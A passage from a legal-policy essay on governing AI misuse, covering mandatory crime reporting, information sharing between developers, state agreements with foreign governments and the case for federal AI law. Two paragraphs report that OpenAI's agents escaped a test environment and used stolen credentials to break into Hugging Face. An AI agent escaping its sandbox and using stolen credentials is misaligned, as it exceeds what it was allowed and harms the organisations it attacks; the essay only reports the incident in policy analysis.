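Federal law already makes private companies report suspected crimes in two areas that developers' misuse teams might copy:

| | Child sexual abuse material | Suspicious bank transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company actually knows of apparent material | The bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime, generally involving $5,000 or more |
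| Duty to look for it | None | Banks must monitor transactions |
| Recipient | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to police | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the U.S. Treasury |
| Deadline | As soon as reasonably possible | Usually 30 days after detection |
| Legal protection for reporting | Immunity from most lawsuits, except for serious misconduct | Broad immunity from civil lawsuits |
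| Volume | About 20.5 million reports in 2024 | About 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023 |
| False-alarm load | Many reports of poor quality, which overload police | Many reports that lead to no visible follow-up |

In both systems the reports go to one national body, so a company in California does not have to work out which of the fifty states to tell about a customer. The national body can also notice when several companies have reported the same person. Neither advantage requires Congress to end the states' role, since state and local police investigate many of the reports.

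The system for reporting child abuse material is a poor model for reporting AI conversations about attacks. An abusive image is usually illegal in itself, and software can recognize copies of known images. A question about water-treatment software is legal, and its meaning depends on who is asking and why. Even with the easier task of reporting abuse material, a 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues, cited by Cheon and colleagues, found problems with report quality and police overload. Reports about AI conversations would require more judgement and probably be less reliable.

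The banking system is a closer comparison, because it also depends on patterns in mostly lawful behaviour, but its record is discouraging. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed large banks and found that a median of about 4% of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Banks have an interest in showing that reports are little used, because they want fewer reporting duties. The figure also understates the reports' value, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. But a bank that risks a penalty for missing a suspicious customer, and none for reporting an innocent one, has a strong incentive to report too much. AI developers would have the same incentive under a law with a vague reporting trigger and broad immunity.

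A duty to report misuse that a developer already knows about would also be legally simpler than a duty to search for it, because compelled scanning raises Fourth Amendment questions.

### Sharing between developers

Developers already share some information voluntarily. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. A company can describe a new type of attack to the others without naming anyone, which lets them all improve their defences. Catching the man in the illustration would require companies to share information about individual customers, which is legally and ethically harder.

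The Stored Communications Act would permit only part of this exchange. A developer may give account records to another private company, so it could share the email address of someone it has banned. It could not share the conversation that explains the ban unless the user had consented or another exception applied. Without that conversation, the second company could not see the evidence for the ban. If a state ran the exchange instead, developers could not routinely submit even the email addresses, because the act limits when they can give account records to government agencies.

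Antitrust law is another concern. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) writes that developers could usefully share information on tasks such as monitoring for illicit requests. He warns that sharing it directly could violate antitrust law, and he proposes a government or private intermediary. The risk looks small for technical warnings, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyberthreat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A joint list of people whom every major developer refuses to serve would be riskier, because competitors would in effect be agreeing on their customers.

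Banks face much the same problem, and since 2001 federal law has let them share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorism, with immunity from lawsuits, if they first notify the Treasury. No equivalent law covers AI developers.

The privacy objection is that people tell chatbots things they would not tell a bank. Cheon and colleagues compare these conversations to confidential counselling, in which a professional may usually break confidence only over a serious threat. A shared record could turn one reviewer's mistake into a ban from every major AI service, and the user might never learn why. Geist (2026), responding to Tumbler Ridge, would first have companies publish their standards for escalating a case and report each year how often they disclose information to the authorities. This transparency would let the public judge whether the standards are too strict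 or too loose before any law requires more reporting, but it would not have identified the second account in time.

Developers could answer much of the objection by sharing less data. They could exchange only account identifiers, and only after a human reviewer has confirmed a serious threat. They could then delete the identifiers after a fixed period unless another company finds a match. Users would also need a way to contest mistakes. This design would miss the man in the illustration, because no company had enough evidence to confirm that he was a threat. To catch him, companies would have to share weak evidence about many people who have done nothing wrong.

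No form of information sharing between companies would cover an open-weight model that someone runs on his own computer. The conversations may exist only on that machine. If police in Ohio have probable cause, they can search it with an ordinary Ohio warrant.

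## Whether a state can deal with foreign governments on AI

A state usually needs federal help to get records from a developer abroad, but it might have other reasons to deal with foreign governments on AI. California, for example, might want to exchange safety tests with a foreign AI institute, or agree with another country that both will limit dangerous training. The Constitution permits some such arrangements and forbids others.

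### Treaties, compacts and looser cooperation

The Constitution's Treaty Clause bars states from entering into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", and Congress cannot waive this ban. The Compact Clause allows a state to make an "Agreement or Compact with another State, or with a foreign Power" if Congress consents. The Constitution defines none of these terms, and Justice Joseph Story complained in 1833 that nobody had explained how a treaty differs from a compact.

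In *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840), the Supreme Court considered whether Vermont's governor could, on his own authority, hand a murder suspect over to officials in Quebec. Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for four justices, described a treaty as a written instrument that countries conclude with the usual diplomatic formalities. He read "agreement" far more broadly, so that even an unwritten understanding between Vermont and Quebec would need Congress's consent. Under that reading, a state could arrange almost nothing with a foreign government by itself. The other four justices who took part did not join his opinion, so it was not binding.

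The Court preferred a narrower reading in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a dispute over the two states' boundary. It reasoned that states need Congress's consent only for arrangements that increase their political power in a way that might interfere with federal supremacy. Two states could, for example, agree to drain a disease-ridden swamp on their border without asking Congress. The Court described treaties as agreements "of a political character", such as military alliances and transfers of territory.

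Later decisions turned this principle into a kind of checklist. A typical compact has four features:

- Each side's commitments take effect only if the other side acts too.
- It covers a particular region.
- It creates a joint body with regulatory power.
- Neither side can change it or leave on its own.

Even an arrangement with all four features needs Congress's consent only if it increases state power at the federal government's expense. To decide that, judges consider whether the states gain powers they would not have alone, whether they give sovereign power to an outside body, and whether each can leave when it likes.

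### California's carbon market with Quebec

The closest precedent for a state agreement on AI is California's agreement with Quebec on greenhouse gases. California caps its industries' emissions and makes companies hold a permit for every ton they emit. Since 2014, companies in either place have been able to use permits from the other. The two governments also auction permits jointly, and the auctions had brought California about $12 billion by early 2020.

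The Trump administration sued in October 2019, arguing that the agreement was either an illegal treaty or a compact made without Congress's consent. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected both claims in *United States v. California* (2020). Judge William Shubb found that the agreement did not resemble an alliance or a transfer of sovereignty, because California and Quebec had each adopted their own emissions target and rules. He also found that it had none of the four features of a compact. For example, the nonprofit company that supported the joint auctions had no regulatory power, and California had changed its own rules more than five times without consulting Quebec.

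Shubb's finding that California was free to leave is more debatable, because the written agreement could end only with every party's consent. But the agreement also preserved each government's right to repeal its own rules, and Ontario, which joined the market in January 2018, left six months later without giving notice. Shubb treated California's legal freedom to leave as decisive, even if leaving might harm the state.

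The Justice Department also cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where the Supreme Court wrote that Massachusetts "cannot negotiate an emissions treaty with China or India". Shubb dismissed this as a stray comment because that case did not concern a treaty, but anyone challenging a state's AI agreement with China would surely quote it. A more serious uncertainty is that the Supreme Court has never explicitly applied its tests for agreements between states to agreements with foreign governments. Both sides in the Quebec case accepted those tests, so Shubb had little reason to consider stricter ones.

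A stricter approach would affect many agreements. States have more than 400 with Canadian provinces alone, according to a book by Michael Glennon and Robert Sloane that Shubb cited. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *California's Cap and Trade Agreement with Quebec Surviving Constitutional Scrutiny* warns that a Supreme Court ruling against the Quebec agreement could put hundreds of cross-border agreements in doubt.

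### State laws that interfere with foreign policy

A state can exceed its authority even without making an agreement with a foreign government. Under a doctrine called foreign affairs preemption, courts strike down state laws that conflict with federal foreign policy, and occasionally laws that intrude on foreign affairs even when there is no specific federal policy.

In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that let a foreigner inherit property in the state only if his own country gave Americans equal inheritance rights and would let him keep what he received. Applying the law had led Oregon judges to pass judgment on communist governments. The Court objected to this even though the Justice Department had told it that the law did not unduly interfere with foreign relations.

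Massachusetts once barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, whose military government was abusing human rights. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust or lift them. The two laws had the same aim, but in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Supreme Court struck down the state law because it conflicted with the federal one, leaving the president with less to offer Burma in return for reform.

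*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the frontier AI laws because it concerned a disclosure law. California required insurers that did business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim on them. President Clinton had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favoured voluntary settlement. The agreements did not expressly displace state law, but five justices held that California's law conflicted with the policy behind them.

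Under these cases, a president cannot cancel a state law just by objecting to it. California taxed multinational companies on a share of their worldwide income, and foreign governments protested. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). Congress had considered bills to forbid the method but passed none, and statements by executive officials did not have the force of law.

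*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) limited the president further. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to, because neither the international ruling nor the president's memorandum was binding law in state courts. The Court described *Garamendi* as a case about presidents' long-standing practice of settling claims with other countries. It is therefore uncertain whether an agreement with China about AI that a president made without Congress would override a state AI law.

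Shubb applied some of these precedents in July 2020, when the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the government's remaining claim against the Quebec agreement. The administration said it was leaving the Paris climate agreement to negotiate a better deal, and that California was undermining this effort. Shubb answered that a plan to negotiate is not yet a policy that a state law can conflict with.

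Shubb then applied the Ninth Circuit's test for state laws that conflict with no specific federal policy. A challenger must show both that the law has no serious claim to address a traditional state responsibility and that it intrudes on federal power over foreign affairs. He thought California had gone beyond its traditional responsibilities, because its legislators had written that they wanted to encourage other countries to act. But the federal government had no concrete evidence of intrusion. In *Crosby*, by contrast, allies had protested, Japan and the European Union had filed complaints at the World Trade Organization, and federal officials had consistently reported that the state law complicated their diplomacy.

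The United States appealed in September 2020, according to Climate Case Chart. It dropped the appeal the next year, after Joe Biden became president, so no higher court reviewed Shubb's rulings.

### Four things a state might do about AI

A state that wanted to act internationally on AI would have several options, and the legal risk rises sharply with the last:

| What the state does | Is there an agreement with a foreign government? | Main legal risk | Likely result |
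|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a memorandum with a foreign AI institute | Yes, but a loose one | Compact Clause, if the memorandum is binding | Valid if either side can leave |
| Adopts a foreign standard in its own law | No | Conflict with a federal statute or agreement | Valid at present |
| Bans a Chinese model | No | Intrusion on foreign affairs | Probably valid for the state's own devices, doubtful for the public |
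| Limits training in return for another country's promise | Yes | Treaty Clause, Compact Clause and foreign affairs | Invalid if binding |

States already sign memoranda with foreign governments. The United Kingdom signed one on trade with Indiana in 2022 and has since signed similar ones with other states. Suppose California and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, agreed to share new ways to detect dangerous capabilities. The arrangement would be looser than the Quebec agreement, since it would not give anything from one place legal effect in the other. California should be able to sign it without Congress's consent.

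The memorandum might not achieve much, however. SB 53 does not give state officials access to the models, so a foreign institute would probably learn more from the developers than from California. If the state did obtain detailed results about weapons, federal secrecy rules and export controls on sensitive technical information could limit what it could send abroad.

Adopting a foreign standard is even safer under the Treaty and Compact Clauses, because a legislature can copy a rule without agreeing to anything. San Francisco wrote the principles of a United Nations treaty on discrimination against women into a city ordinance in 1998, although the United States has never ratified the treaty. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. California could also accept compliance with the European Union's AI Act in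 place of some of its own rules, as it may now accept federal incident-reporting standards. A statute that automatically adopts the EU's future rules is a harder case, because many state constitutions limit how far legislators can delegate their lawmaking power.

President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Under *Barclays* and *Medellín*, that statement would not invalidate a California law based on European rules. A federal statute could invalidate such a law. An executive agreement with the European Union might also do so, but California would have a good argument from *Medellín* that it did not.

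Legislators should be careful about how they describe their aims. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested to guide state policy, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote that California's governance of AI could set "a trailblazing example with worldwide impact". Writing that ambition into a statute would help a challenger show, as in the Quebec case, that the law went beyond a traditional state responsibility. A statute that aims to protect Californians from cyberattacks and weapons would be easier to defend, even if other countries later copied it.

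### Bans on Chinese models

In early 2025 the governors of Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from government devices. A state has a strong interest in protecting its own data, and the bans leave private citizens free to use the model. But the Massachusetts law in *Crosby* also concerned what the state could buy, so a state cannot defend every such rule by calling it a purchasing decision. Massachusetts was trying to change how Burma treated its people, so Texas would have to show that it was protecting its computers rather than putting pressure on China.

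A ban covering the general public would be much harder to defend. Montana banned TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, in 2023, but a federal judge blocked the ban before it took effect (*Alario v. Knudsen*, 2023). He thought it probably violated the First Amendment, and that Montana's real concern was China, which is a matter for the federal government. A statewide ban on DeepSeek's chatbot would face the same objections.

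A state could not solve the problem by pointing out that federal officials also distrust Chinese AI, because *Crosby* shows that a state law can interfere with federal policy even when both governments want the same thing. One such official, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, called Chinese models dangerous in November 2026 and claimed that any AI-based attack comes from them (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). His claim about attacks was false, because agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that July.

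A state would be safer regulating the danger without naming a country. For example, a rule against offering any model that helps users make nerve agents would also protect residents from dangerous American models.

### A promise to limit training

Suppose California and another country each promised to ban the training of models above a certain size for as long as the other did the same. California could already ban such training within its own borders, so the promise would not give it a new power. But each side's limit would depend on the other's, which is typical of a compact, and the agreement would look even more like a compact if neither side could leave at will. Because it would restrict a technology that both national governments consider militarily important, it would also be much closer to the "political" agreements in *Virginia v. Tennessee* than a market in carbon permits is.

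An AI agreement between California and a foreign government would probably be lawful if each passed its own law, kept the right to repeal it, and described the arrangement as a statement of intent. This approach worked for carbon trading because each side gained from a larger market while the arrangement lasted and could carry on alone if it ended. But a country that gives up a powerful AI system needs to know that its rival will not build one next year. California could not lawfully give that assurance, because it would have to remain free to repeal its law.

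The other country would also get very little, because a developer could move its training to Texas or Oregon and California could not stop it. Congress could partly solve the problem by consenting to a compact, which would probably give the agreement the force of federal law. But the limit would still cover only one state, and a Congress that wanted to restrict training could do so nationally.

Federal lawyers would also have a stronger foreign affairs argument than they had in the Quebec case. If the president were negotiating limits on AI with China, a separate offer from California would give away something he wanted to trade. If a Chinese official then cited California's promise as a reason to refuse a federal proposal, federal lawyers would have the kind of evidence that Shubb found missing.

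### What only the national government can offer

A foreign government that limits its own AI companies will want the United States to limit all American AI companies in return. The federal government can promise this in a treaty, if two-thirds of the Senate agrees, or Congress can pass a law. Under *Medellín*, some treaties do not bind state courts unless Congress also passes a law to implement them.

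The federal government also controls exports, including the sale of advanced chips to China. These controls have repeatedly affected talks about AI. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In September 2026 the United States kept chip controls out of its proposal to China for an AI alert system, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The federal government can offer China more chips in return for limits on dangerous AI, but California cannot, even though many of the companies that design the chips are based there.

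Each country would also want to check that the other was keeping its promise. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors worked outside a rocket-motor factory in Magna, Utah, while American inspectors watched a Soviet factory in Votkinsk. The federal government could admit inspectors to Utah in exchange for the same access to Votkinsk, which Utah could not have obtained on its own. Checking an agreement to limit AI training might require similar access to data centres, as well as satellites or other intelligence to look for undeclared sites.

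The United States and China are still far from an agreement of this kind. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. On September 25, 2026, after Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words to announce the channel, in a statement reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

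Progress since then has been slow. Bessent said on November 10 the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in mid-November the channel was not yet operating, and the two governments still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

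Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting mentioned this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more vaguely, as a wish to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). An unwritten understanding like this is no more binding than a state's memorandum. The federal government has the power to make firmer commitments but has not used it so far.

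State law may still affect how well the channel works, for example through incident reporting. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu argues that debates about US-China AI competition tend to overlook state and local governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

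In the United States, only state laws require such reports from frontier developers. California's SB 53 lets state officials pass the reports on to the federal government, which could then warn Beijing. But developers normally have 15 days to report to California, which is far too long in an emergency.

The state laws may also miss the incidents that matter most to China. Triolo thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be that an AI agent had gained unauthorized access to websites in the other country. If nobody were hurt and the damage were modest, the three frontier laws usually wouldn't require the developer to report the break-in, so the US government might learn of it from the Chinese government.

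## Whether gaps in state power justify federal regulation

Some supporters of federal AI regulation go straight from the limits on state power to the need for a national law. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious misuse of AI often crosses state or national borders.
2. Each state's legal powers run out at some of those borders.
3. The states cannot close the gaps by working together.
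4. The federal government has the legal power and the practical ability to close them.
5. The country therefore needs federal authority over serious misuse.

### Where state power runs out

The first premise is mostly true. An attacker can open an account from anywhere, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter used an American company's model from Canada. Some serious cases will stay within one state, as when a Californian uses a California company's model to attack Sacramento, but the argument doesn't depend on every case crossing a border.

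Some recent calls for federal action rely on incidents that are weak evidence of a gap in state power. In September 2026, attorneys general from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress to regulate the AI industry. EFE's *Veinticinco estados de EE. UU. instan al Congreso* reports that their letter cited the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials. No user asked for that attack, and the company that ran the test is in California. California had the power to regulate the test but did not prevent the attack.

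The second premise is true of only some state powers. A developer's home state can regulate the developer's staff, and any state can set conditions on products that companies offer there. State power is much weaker when the user lives elsewhere or the developer is abroad.

Two gaps in state power would remain even if all fifty states agreed. States cannot make treaties, and if the federal Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, states cannot let developers share users' conversations more freely than the act allows.

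### Why states leave costs to one another

States might still close the other gaps together. The best-known reason to doubt this comes from law professors Robert Cooter and Neil Siegel's theory of collective action federalism. As Ilya Somin explains in a review for Jotwell, members of a group may all want something, but each has little reason to contribute if the others will provide it anyway. States often failed to contribute to national defence for this reason in the 1780s, before the Constitution. Cooter and Siegel interpret Congress's listed powers as a way to solve such problems.

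Suppose the states set up a joint office to detect AI-assisted attacks. It costs $50 million a year and prevents $500 million of damage, and if a state withholds its share, the office prevents proportionately less. A state with 4% of the country's population owes $2 million. Its payment prevents $20 million of damage nationwide, but only $800,000 of that would have fallen on its own residents, so the state gains by not paying. California has about 12% of the population. It would pay $6 million and prevent $7.2 million of damage to Californians, so it would gain by paying even if no other state did. Every state would be better off if they all paid, but on these figures only California gains from its own payment.

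The theory that states underinvest in protecting people elsewhere explains their spending better than their rules. New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws although much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere, perhaps partly because companies based in California bear most of the compliance costs. States may therefore spend too little on work they have to fund themselves, such as testing models and hiring investigators, and pass too many rules whose costs fall on outsiders. Both tendencies are reasons to decide these matters nationally.

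### Matching laws, joint lawsuits and compacts

The simplest way for states to cooperate is to pass the same law. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls this "reverse federalism" and argues that states can create a national standard in practice by copying one another. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and the company has an interest in how far these laws go. He wants states to limit them to safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and warns against "policy creep".

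States have so far moved faster than Congress. Three enacted similar laws within about ten months, although the laws differ on audits and deadlines. If one state has no such law, that matters little for a service sold nationwide, because the company must comply with the stricter states' laws anyway. It matters more for open weights, because a developer with no business elsewhere could publish a model from a state without such a law.

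Attorneys general can act together without waiting for legislators. Eight of them, seven Republicans and one Democrat, sued OpenAI on the same day, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. They filed separate but similar complaints in their own states' courts, mainly over the safety of young users. *Does the logic of collective action explain federalism doctrine?*, a reply to Cooter and Siegel, uses attorneys general as an example of voluntary cooperation among states. It concedes that such coalitions do not bind their members, so it can be hard to detect or punish a state that stops cooperating. Joint lawsuits also work better after an injury than before one.

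A compact can bind its member states, but it is hard to negotiate. Siegel counts only about 200 compacts in *A Collective-Action Theory of the Constitution's Federal Structure* (The Volokh Conspiracy) and notes that they usually involve few states. Every member has to agree, and agreement gets much harder as the number of members grows, because some states hold out for better terms and others wait to benefit without joining.

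Low-level radioactive waste is a discouraging precedent. In 1980 Congress made each state responsible for its own waste from hospitals, power plants and industry, and encouraged groups of states to build shared disposal sites through compacts. But each state had reason to want the site elsewhere. According to *Interstate Compacts Can't Solve Collective Bads Problems*, site studies cost more than $400 million, and after more than 15 years no one had begun to dig. Congress had tried to make states comply by requiring those that missed a deadline to take ownership of the waste, but the Supreme Court struck down that penalty in *New York v. United States* (1992). A site in Texas finally opened in 2012.

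An AI compact would be easier in one respect than a waste compact, because no state would have to accept a dump. But it would achieve little without California, where most of the large developers are, so California could demand almost any terms. The third premise is therefore too strong. States can cooperate on published rules and lawsuits, but they are much less likely to fund a permanent joint office, and they cannot repeal a federal statute or negotiate a treaty.

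### Federal capacity and federal will

Congress's power to regulate frontier developers is hardly in doubt, so the fourth premise depends on whether the federal government is able and willing to use it. The best argument that it is able concerns expertise. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) argue in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that federal agencies will attract the necessary technical staff far more easily than states will. They think federal expertise is most needed for general-purpose models and their most extreme risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons.

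Lehane adds that state officials lack access to classified systems. This seriously limits some tests. An evaluator judging how much a model would help someone make a weapon may need to know which steps weapons programmes have found difficult, and governments keep much of that secret.

Federal officials already do some of this work. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their new models before release. But Fu and Phillips-Robins thought in 2025 that the United States was far behind Britain's AI Security Institute in technical capacity.

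The federal government can also act quickly when it wants to. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which calls the result a licensing scheme in practice. No state could have imposed nationality limits on exports. But officials acted without a statute written for frontier models, so nothing obliges them to intervene when a similar model appears.

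Federal officials' willingness to act has changed several times. President Biden issued an order in 2023 that focused on AI's risks, and the Trump administration then set out to remove rules that it thought slowed the industry. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, a senior White House adviser spoke of releasing such models only after developers had proved them safe. The order that followed in June made the reviews voluntary, as CSIS notes. Trump has since dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. Congress left Washington for the midterm elections without passing a law.

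Federal agencies can be slow even on the president's priorities. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws required several agencies to complete tasks by March 11, 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that only the Justice Department met the deadline.

Industry lobbying is not clearly a reason to trust states more than Congress. An opinion piece in Gulf Today claims that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, but it gives no source. It also says that technology companies often help draft state bills.

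Somin's objection to collective action federalism, that Congress can cause nationwide problems as well as solve them, applies even without lobbyists. His example is the federal limit on wheat production that the Supreme Court upheld in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). The limit helped farm states but raised food prices during the Great Depression, and no state acting alone could have raised prices nationwide. Likewise, if Congress passed a weak AI law that displaced state laws, no state could offer its residents anything better. The fourth premise is sound about federal power and fairly sound about capacity, but it rests on the assumption that Congress and the president will use them.

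### The reply for the states

Defenders of state authority can accept every gap in state power and still argue that state laws protect people well beyond state borders. The Gulf Today piece points out that many companies changed their products nationwide to comply with California's privacy law instead of building separate versions for the other 49 states. A state law on frontier AI can have the same effect. If California makes a developer keep its promise to screen accounts, and the developer uses one screening system for everyone, Texans benefit even if Texas does nothing. But the screening doesn't protect them from an attacker who uses a foreign model or one he has downloaded.

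Tort law, which is mostly state law and lets injured people sue for damages, also operates without a new agency. Legal scholars disagree about how much it can do. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the main policy problem, which is that a developer can create risks for other people without paying for them. He was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), which he describes as treating tort law mostly as a gap-filler until proper regulation exists.

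Ketan Ramakrishnan has since become more critical of relying on tort law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls liability inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse". Society depends on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, but a company that finds a danger may be easier to sue than one that never looked. He concludes that the country urgently needs rules that apply before harm occurs and give government or neutral experts the power to investigate developers.

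Liability is also less effective when a catastrophe causes more damage than the responsible company can pay for. If an attack causes $100 billion in damage and the company is worth $5 billion, the victims can recover at most 5% of their losses, unless the company has insurance. Because the company would not pay for the other 95%, it has too little financial reason to prevent the attack. This problem is smaller for the richest developers, but even they could not compensate people who had died.

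The states' simplest argument, that a partial safeguard is better than none, is usually correct, although the benefit can be smaller than it looks. The man in the water-plant example could take refused requests to a second model, but the refusals would still delay him and might leave him with worse answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, so the state laws are partial safeguards even for the companies they cover.

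Kevin Frazier answers that people elsewhere did not elect the legislators who write these rules. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, told a House subcommittee that this resembled New York's practice, before the Constitution, of charging fees to every vessel that passed through its waters. Ship owners from elsewhere had to pay the fees but had no say in them.

This is the best objection to letting one large state set national policy, and it is stronger for rules about training because separate training runs are expensive. But Ohioans also have no vote when California chooses not to regulate. If California repealed its frontier law, Ohioans would be exposed to whatever risks California's developers chose to take, and they did not elect those companies' executives. Frazier's point is therefore a good reason for Congress, where every state has representatives, to decide.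 Until Congress does, it is not much of a reason to prefer the companies' choices to California's.

### How Congress treated earlier technologies

Congress has often had to divide authority over a new technology with the states. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that it has usually displaced state law for one of three purposes: to prevent conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one state from imposing its preferences on the rest, or to use federal expertise. For example, when food companies feared conflicting state labelling laws in the late 1980s, Congress wrote national rules that states could enforce but not change.

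In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Congress replaced it with a much weaker national standard, which President Obama signed in 2016, less than a month after Vermont's law took effect. About half the states had similar proposals pending, and many experts thought the labels would mislead consumers.

By these standards, the case for uniform AI rules was weak in September 2025, when Fu and Phillips-Robins found no serious conflict among state laws on model development. The three frontier laws states have passed since then largely agree, so that finding mostly still holds. The need for federal expertise has grown as models have become more capable.

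Their most important finding for AI is that Congress does not typically displace state law without a federal replacement. The closest to an exception is airline deregulation in 1978, when Congress cut back federal control of fares and routes and barred states from regulating them.

Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar state laws unless it also creates a scheme that regulates private businesses. But Congress might be able to meet this constitutional requirement while putting very little in place of the state rules it removes. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court described the airline law as valid because it gave airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes. Congress could try similar wording for AI developers.

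Federal control of nuclear safety is extensive, and it replaces state regulation with substantial federal oversight. At first the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. After accidents that included a fatal one in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966, Congress created a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It licenses commercial reactors and keeps two inspectors at each plant.

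States lost the power to regulate reactor safety, but people injured by radiation could still sue under state law. Karen Silkwood worked at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma and became contaminated. After she died in a car crash, her father sued the company, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a divided Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar such an award. The dissenters objected that punishing a company for unsafe conduct regulates safety, and they were right that a large award can change a company's behaviour much as a rule can. Congress had accepted this tension between federal regulation and state damages awards, and it also capped the industry's total liability for an accident.

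California set the first American limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s, to reduce smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers accepted separate rules in one state, but they asked for national standards when New York, Pennsylvania and others considered their own. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission rules for new vehicles and let only California seek a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards but not write their own.

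California's waivers have depended heavily on who holds power in Washington. The first Trump administration withdrew part of one in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking three newer waivers, and California sued.

If Congress followed the nuclear precedent for AI, a federal agency would inspect frontier developers in place of the states, and the victims of the water-plant attack could still sue under state law. If it followed the emissions precedent, it would set a national rule and let one state adopt stricter rules under a waiver. That would work well for audits and incident reports, because a developer can meet a stricter state's demands without changing its model. A waiver would be a poor fit for training rules, because a developer, unlike a carmaker, cannot cheaply build two versions, so the state with the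 waiver would still set national policy.

### Which claims the argument supports

The argument supports a federal law, at least for work that states cannot do or are unlikely to pay for. Many state officials agree. Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator, said that strong federal regulation of catastrophic AI risk would be better than fifty different state laws, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September also wanted federal oversight, even though they enforce state law and have no obvious interest in exaggerating its limits.

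Justifying exclusive federal law also requires showing that state rules would obstruct the federal one or would impose burdens on people in other states that outweigh the rules' benefits. This is plausible for limits on training and for conflicting testing requirements, but much less so for a duty to publish a safety plan. The attorneys general asked Congress not to preempt state regulation and to let them enforce the federal rules, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

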